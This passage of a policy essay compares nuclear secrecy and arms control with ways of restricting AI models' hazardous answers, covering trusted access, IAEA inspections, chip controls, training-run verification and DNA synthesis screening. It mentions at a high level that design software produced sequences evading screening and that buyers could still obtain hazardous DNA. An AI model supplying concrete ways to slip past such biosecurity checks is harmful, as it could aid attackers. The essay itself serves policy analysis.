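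Nobody can fully explain such a refusal to the user. When Wellerstein asks why a document is secret, a full answer would often reveal the secret. An independent reviewer with a clearance could at least check a sample of refusals and report whether they were reasonable, which would be better than asking users to trust the company.

### When most users are civilians

Clearances work best in an organisation that controls who comes in and what they work on. The Manhattan Project could reject applicants, search its workers' desks and keep them away from other teams. A company that offers a chatbot to the public has none of these powers over most of its users, and it would be unreasonable to put each of them through the background check required of a warhead designer.

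Trusted access is a milder version of the clearance system for the few people who need hazardous information. The history of nuclear secrecy suggests that vetting people is not enough. Fuchs was a spy with all the access his work required, but compartments limited what any one spy could learn. The equivalent for AI is to restrict each approved team to its own subject, as OpenAI's contracts already require.

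Civilian demand also makes broad restrictions hard to maintain. The 1954 Act loosened nuclear secrecy because companies wanted to build power stations, and demand from banks and online shops later helped loosen restrictions on encryption. Similarly, Anthropic narrowed Fable's biology classifier within two months of the model's release. Restrictions on AI will probably last longer if they begin with a small set of subjects that civilians rarely need.

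Deciding what belongs in that set takes negotiation. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich disputes the common claim that nuclear technology, unlike AI, has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses. Most nuclear crises were partly arguments about where the line was, and governments settled on rules they could all accept. In the United States, university and weapons physicists jointly wrote the guide to what scientists could publish about laser fusion. A similar mix of specialists could set the boundaries for a model, along with teachers and doctors, who know which harmless questions people ask.

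### Why biology is different

Nuclear weapons research was restricted almost as soon as it began. The basic physics was public, but government employees and contractors produced most of the later knowledge in secret, and the government could classify their reports the day they wrote them. Biologists, by contrast, have been publishing hazardous findings for decades, usually for good medical reasons, and no law automatically makes a discovery about a virus secret.

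The physicists also had unusually few people to persuade. In early 1939 only two groups were doing the experiment that most worried Szilard, and one editor saw nearly every important American paper. Joliot's refusal still ruined the plan. An agreement among biologists would have to include a vast number of laboratories, many journals, and websites where scientists post results without waiting for an editor.

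In 1975, biologists at Asilomar agreed on voluntary safety rules for their own research, with little government involvement. Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues compare this with Szilard's campaign, since in both cases a few scientists raised the alarm and others objected that restrictions threatened scientific freedom. But the Asilomar rules governed how to do experiments safely, which is much easier to accept than a ban on publishing their results.

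Secrecy would also do more harm in biology. A doctor facing an outbreak can't wait six years for research on the virus, as physicists could for the papers withheld until 1946. But a biological attacker doesn't need a $60 million plant to make nuclear material. If a lack of information is a larger part of what stops such an attacker, keeping a dangerous detail secret matters more than it did for the bomb, even though it is harder.

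The physicists' methods are therefore most useful for new and unusually hazardous results, such as the datasets that Bloomfield and colleagues want to restrict. Breit planned to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Szilard wanted to pay young scientists extra, because they had not yet made their names and would lose most by not publishing. A biology journal could similarly record the date of a discovery, send the sensitive data to approved laboratories, and set itself a deadline to publish the data or justify a further delay.

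## Which other parts of nuclear arms control could apply to AI?

The parts of nuclear arms control that control scarce physical things apply best to AI. Governments can count the chips that companies use to train models and require checks on orders for DNA, but they can't count the copies of a published model or the answers people get from it.

In 1963, when knowledge of the bomb's principles was already spreading, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might be able to build nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only nine have them today. In Asterisk, Carl Robichaud, a funder of nuclear security work, attributes this partly to treaties, inspections and trade rules, which made it harder for states to get a bomb, and to alliances, which gave them less reason to want one.

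### How the regime restrains states

Every nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, known as fissile material, and making either takes large, expensive plants. Civilian nuclear power also involves uranium and plutonium, so other countries need a way to tell whether a state is diverting them to weapons.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, members that had already tested nuclear weapons promised to negotiate towards disarmament, though without a deadline, and not to share the weapons technology. The other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return they can get help with nuclear power and other peaceful uses. Robichaud compares the early treaty to a white picket fence, because it showed what its members intended but did little to stop them from breaking their promises.

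The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states keep their commitments. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes the procedure. A state declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors measure the material, compare it with the state's accounts and confirm the layout of the plant, while cameras and automatic counters monitor it between visits. Measuring everything would cost too much, so the agency measures enough to have a 90–95% chance of detecting the diversion of a "significant quantity" (roughly what one weapon requires) of the most sensitive material. Critics think the agency sets these quantities too high.

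India never joined the treaty, and its 1974 nuclear test alarmed the countries that export nuclear equipment. They agreed on a "trigger list" of items they would sell only under IAEA inspection. They also formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets voluntary guidelines for sensitive exports.

Alliances gave many states less reason to want a bomb. The United States promised to protect allies in Europe and Asia that did not build one, and the Soviet Union suppressed its own allies' nuclear ambitions. States that cheated risked sanctions or an attack, as when Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Robichaud thinks a shared norm may have mattered more than any of this, since most governments now see little military or political value in nuclear weapons.

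### Failures of the regime

Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities under the standard inspection agreements without the IAEA noticing, and Iraq came close to building a weapon before the 1991 Gulf War. IAEA inspectors concentrated on the sites that states had declared, and Baker finds no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from one of those sites.

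The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme led to the Additional Protocol, a stricter agreement that lets inspectors visit many more places at 24 hours' notice. About 140 states have accepted it, but it is voluntary, and the agency still relies on tips from national intelligence services to find secret sites. Baker knows of no major failure under the protocol, but only Iran is known to have pursued a weapons programme while applying it, so that record covers very few real attempts.

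North Korea secretly extracted plutonium while a member of the treaty, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty also allows members to enrich uranium for civilian use, so a patient state can get very close to building a weapon without breaking the rules.

The regime did even less to restrain states that already had the bomb. When the Cold War ended, the United States and the Soviet Union had 57,000 nuclear weapons between them. They later agreed on large cuts, but New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026 (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*).

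Governments strengthened the rules after these shocks, over about three decades. Robichaud concludes that nobody should despair if the first rules for AI look weak. That conclusion is less reassuring for open-weight models, because stricter rules after a disaster would not control the existing copies of the model that caused it.

### Nuclear controls and their nearest counterparts

The table compares each part of the regime with the closest way of controlling access to a model's answers.

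| Nuclear control | What it did | What it relied on | Nearest counterpart for AI access | Does the condition hold? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control of fissile material | Kept bomb fuel from most states | The material is scarce and hard to make | Keeping weights private | Only until somebody publishes or steals them, because copying costs almost nothing |
| IAEA inspection | Checked that states did not divert declared material | Inspectors can measure the material | Outside tests of safeguards and audits of who has access | Partly: inspectors can test a hosted model but can't find private copies |
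| The NPT's bargain | Offered peaceful technology in return for restraint | Suppliers had something that states could not easily get elsewhere | Access to the best hosted models for countries that restrict hazardous ones | Weakly, because anyone can download a model a few months older without promising anything |
| Supplier agreements | Made sensitive equipment harder to buy | A few exporters made it and agreed on rules | Common rules for developers and cloud companies | Partly: few companies make leading models, but one that publishes its weights can undo the others' restraint |
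| Security guarantees | Gave allies less reason to want a bomb | States wanted protection that a stronger ally could provide | Shared vaccines and help during outbreaks | Perhaps for states, but not for a person who wants to kill |
| Sanctions and force | Made cheating costly | Others could identify the cheat, which had a lot to lose | Fines for companies and sanctions on states | Yes for known companies and states, rarely for anonymous users |
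| The norm against the bomb | Made acquiring one look illegitimate | People had seen what happened to Hiroshima | A norm against releasing models that give expert help with such weapons | Not yet, because developers disagree and no comparable disaster has occurred |

The nuclear arms controls that apply best to AI are those that depend on a known organisation with something to lose. This is encouraging for rules on the few companies that train leading models, but it helps much less with someone who has already downloaded one.

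### Plutonium and files

Nuclear inspectors look for missing material, such as when a state declares 100 kilograms of plutonium and they find only 90. Copying a model's weights leaves the original intact, so an inspector who finds the file where the company said it would be still can't tell whether copies exist.

Weights are also easy to move. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. It would take a little over two hours to download at one gigabit per second. By contrast, Klyman and Piliero point out in *AI and the A-bomb* (2024) that other countries can fairly easily notice shipments of reactors, fuel and centrifuges.

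Arms inspectors have also relied on measurements that neither side could easily dispute. Fujimoto and Benz describe two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, although a treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads emitted. AI has no equivalent instrument for detecting in advance whether a system will cause harm. Tests such as BioTIER can show whether a model refuses particular questions, but the result no longer applies once somebody alters the model.

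Klyman and Piliero conclude that the differences between AI and nuclear weapons outweigh the similarities. They argue that a reactor can produce electricity without anyone enriching uranium to bomb grade, but a model has no separate peaceful mode. Röhrlich's history of disputes over the boundary between peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology suggests that it is less clear than they make it sound. Even so, negotiators could set the limit on enrichment as a measurable percentage, whereas a boundary between acceptable and dangerous biology has to rest on specialists' judgements about individual questions.

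Klyman and Piliero also stress that private firms lead AI development. In 2023, firms built 51 notable models, while governments built only two. This complicates an AI treaty but does not rule one out, because nuclear inspections already cover commercial plants. The Outer Space Treaty, which Klyman and Piliero recommend as a model, makes countries responsible for what their companies do in space. A similar rule for AI would give a government a reason to check a company's open-weight model before release.

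The operator of a hosted model can block answers and close accounts, so the claim that preventing the misuse of a finished model will be "next to impossible" is too strong. It is nearly true of models whose weights have been published.

### Chips as a choke point

Most writing about AI and arms control concerns limits on building powerful models and rarely covers who may get which answers. The most common proposal is to control the specialised chips that developers use for training. These chips are physical objects, few companies can make the best ones, and a large training site uses so much electricity that it is hard to hide. Klyman and Piliero wrote in 2024 that the United States and China controlled more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI.

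Baker considers how governments might verify a treaty on AI training. Such a treaty might, for example, require a developer to stop training a model once its hacking ability reaches an agreed level. Mechanisms built into the chips would provide evidence of how the developer was using the chips. Inspectors would check that the chips were at declared sites and that nobody had tampered with the mechanisms. They would also look for chips going to secret sites.

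Companies would worry that data centre inspections could expose them to spying, and governments would worry about the cost. Baker argues that states overcame comparable problems in nuclear arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less. Baker's optimism depends on engineers developing ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and on governments setting up an incomplete system early so that they can expand it quickly when they have the political will.

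Even a perfect chip inspection system would do little about models already released. Running a trained model for one person, or modifying it, can take so little computing power that inspectors would never notice. A government that wanted to stop such uses would have to control ordinary computers.

A limit on training also gets weaker with time. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years. To keep covering such models, a treaty would have to lower its threshold 27-fold, and would then cover many more harmless models. Models can also gain ability by working longer on each answer, without any new training.

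Chip controls could still indirectly affect access to dangerous answers if governments approved large training runs only when the developer filtered the data. Checking the filter would be harder than counting chips, since inspectors would need to see training data that companies guard closely. Testing the finished model before the developer publishes it might be more practical.

### How much checking would governments accept?

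In early 1963, the United States wanted seven inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but each one was also an opportunity to spy. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

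*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses this episode to examine a hypothetical deal in which the United States and China would declare and monitor every training run above a certain size. The deal would aim to warn each side about what models the other was building, without limiting how capable those models could be.

Daley warns that records proving compliance might also reveal how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, or which sites do military work. With better analysis, a rival could learn more from the same records, including old ones. No instrument can determine how much doubt is acceptable, so opponents of a deal can present any conceivable way of cheating as proof that the deal won't work.

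A country that fears spying will share less information, so its rival becomes more doubtful and demands more access. Daley would design monitoring to reveal as little as possible beyond whether a country is complying, and would let the inspected country check what information leaves its sites. Joint technical tests could begin before formal negotiations. Daley expects these measures to slow the cycle but not end it.

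Baker and Daley mainly disagree about whether governments can solve these problems one at a time. There is some historical support for both views. The Soviet Union refused inspections under the first arms limitation agreements in 1972, which relied on satellites instead, but accepted them for medium-range missiles in 1987. Attitudes can change a great deal, but that change took 15 years, and AI may be very different in another 15.

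An agreement to limit dangerous answers would be easier to verify than one to limit training. Each government could put questions to the other country's public models, or download the open-weight ones and test altered versions, without entering a data centre. These tests would miss models that a company uses only internally, but the public can't question those.

Daley observes that detecting a forbidden training run after people have copied the model provides information but no warning. The same is true of detecting a dangerous open-weight model after people have copied it. An agreement would therefore need models to be tested before publication, which requires the developer's cooperation. Governments would also have to choose the test questions carefully, especially those about nuclear weapons, because a detailed list could reveal what they consider secret.

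The United States and China have begun talks on AI but announced nothing this specific. Axios reported in September 2026 that they had agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for incidents. President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November and said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Voice of America reported that the US Treasury Secretary also described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks mentioned it.

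Small steps might suit such an early stage. In *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, McNamara (2024) recommends a Cold War idea called graduated reciprocation, in which one side makes a modest concession and invites the other to match it. For example, one country could require CBRN tests before any open-weight release and ask the other to do the same. The paper is about the race between great powers, not access to answers. McNamara also thinks that talking about AI as an arms race makes the competition more dangerous, and hopes experts can help establish norms, as scientists did for nuclear weapons.

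Rivals can also share safety technology. According to Klyman and Piliero, the United States shared with the Soviet Union its method of locking nuclear weapons with codes, because each side was safer if the other's weapons were secure. Methods for filtering training data or screening questions are good candidates for sharing too, because no government gains if a rival's chatbot helps a terrorist start an epidemic.

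### Checking orders for DNA

The closest equivalent to plutonium in biology is synthetic DNA, which companies make to order, though it is less scarce. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes DNA synthesis as the point where a digital design becomes a physical molecule, which makes it a natural place for a safeguard.

The think tank IFP reached a similar conclusion after comparing over 200 other places to intervene, from pipettes to safety cabinets. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) explains that an order for DNA shows who the customer is and what they want to make, while an order for pipettes reveals almost nothing about the customer's purpose. Only about 200 companies worldwide make DNA long enough to contain whole genes.

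But synthetic DNA is much harder to control than fissile material. Thousands of legitimate laboratories need it, and it keeps getting cheaper. The DNA for one viral genome cost $300,000 in 2002 and would now cost under $1,000. Some laboratories can also make DNA on benchtop machines. IFP wants these machines to have the same checks but knows of nobody who works full-time on securing them.

Many large suppliers have screened orders voluntarily for over a decade. But IFP found that, as of June 2026, no government had yet put a general screening requirement into effect, and that tests had shown a determined buyer could still obtain hazardous sequences. Companies that screen pay for checks that their competitors can skip. Software can reduce this cost; in one study, checking a customer with AI assistance cost $1.18, compared with $14.04 for a human reviewer, and was at least as accurate.

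IFP's goal is for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. Screening by only some suppliers can still deter attackers who don't know which ones screen, because any order may get them reported to the police. If attackers knew of even one careless supplier, they could order from it and avoid the others' checks. IFP compares this with hidden radio transmitters in cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities where fewer than 2% of cars had transmitters, because thieves couldn't tell which cars had them.

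Suppose a buyer places a dangerous order with a randomly chosen supplier, and screening catches 90% of such orders. The buyer's chance of being caught is 18% if 20% of suppliers screen, and 72% if 80% do. In IFP's own, more detailed model, screening by a few suppliers achieves almost nothing, and the benefits rise quickly once more than 50–60% take part.

This is an international problem because about 33% of suppliers are in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the European Union. American and European laws would cover only 36% of suppliers, well below the level at which IFP expects large benefits. Adding China would bring the total to 69%, and reaching 80% would still require other countries to pass laws or suppliers there to screen voluntarily. Some Chinese suppliers already screen voluntarily, and rules about what publicly funded laboratories may buy can influence suppliers abroad.

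Lawmakers in the United States, the European Union and New Zealand have proposed screening requirements, and the UK has made mandatory screening a priority. IFP cites an estimate that each pound spent on mandatory screening in the UK would bring £3.50 in benefits. An estimate like this depends heavily on how likely a man-made pandemic is, which nobody knows.

AI may also make screening less reliable. Many screening programs compare orders with lists of known dangerous sequences, and researchers have shown that protein-design software can produce variants that such programs miss. The researchers later patched the gap they found. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* argues that fixed lists will not be enough once new organisms become easier to design. IFP agrees that this problem needs solving but considers it less urgent than getting more suppliers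 to screen. That priority seems right, because better programs don't stop dangerous orders from going through suppliers that don't use them.

### RAND's nine measures

*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026), which RAND published in August 2026, places DNA screening within a larger set of defences. It covers only biological attacks at least about ten times as bad as COVID-19, and focuses on stopping them before the biological agent is released. Its nine measures serve four purposes: managing access to information, disrupting access to materials, detecting misuse early, and deterring attackers.

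RAND's analysts sorted possible attackers into six profiles, from a lone person with few resources to a state whose science nearly matches that of the United States. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes the trade-off they found between deterring attackers and blocking them. Individuals and ideologically driven groups may be hard to deter, but a lack of information or materials can stop them. Blocking a state mostly doesn't work because it can make its own materials and train its own models, but other countries can deter it because it has territory, an economy and leaders who want to survive.

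Most controls on AI access, including classifiers and trusted access, are therefore defences against individuals and small groups. They are not failures if a state can get around them, but a government would be wrong to treat them as a defence against a state's weapons programme. The nuclear regime's treaties and guarantees, by contrast, were mainly about states, and it could rely on the difficulty of getting fissile material to stop most individuals.

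States are harder to deter from using biological weapons than nuclear weapons. A missile's path shows where it came from, but an outbreak may look natural, and a country that doesn't expect to be identified has less to fear. Inspections have helped little so far, as the Biological Weapons Convention has no standing inspection system. This is partly because the same equipment can serve peaceful and military purposes. Daley notes that a fermenter might contain beer, a vaccine or a weapon.

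Another way to deter an attack is to make it less likely to succeed. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026), who was also lead author on RAND's report, connects deterrence with the ability to respond rapidly to outbreaks. A government has less reason to use a disease as a weapon if it expects its enemy to detect the disease quickly and distribute vaccines. This might not discourage a group that cares more about spreading terror than about military results. But unlike a limit on answers, a better outbreak response would also help against natural diseases.

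RAND's analysts also want AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies to combine their warning signs, since what each sees alone may look like noise. A DNA order is a useful second check on a flagged conversation because it is a different kind of evidence, although an honest virologist may well trigger both warnings. The companies would also need strict rules about sharing customers' data.

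Several of the measures become weaker if the United States acts alone, and the hardest would take more than four years to build. Four years is about seven to twelve times the estimated lag between the best hosted models and open-weight ones. Guerra told Owens that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology. If governments wait until it does before they start building these defences, open-weight models will probably have the same abilities years before the slowest defences are ready.
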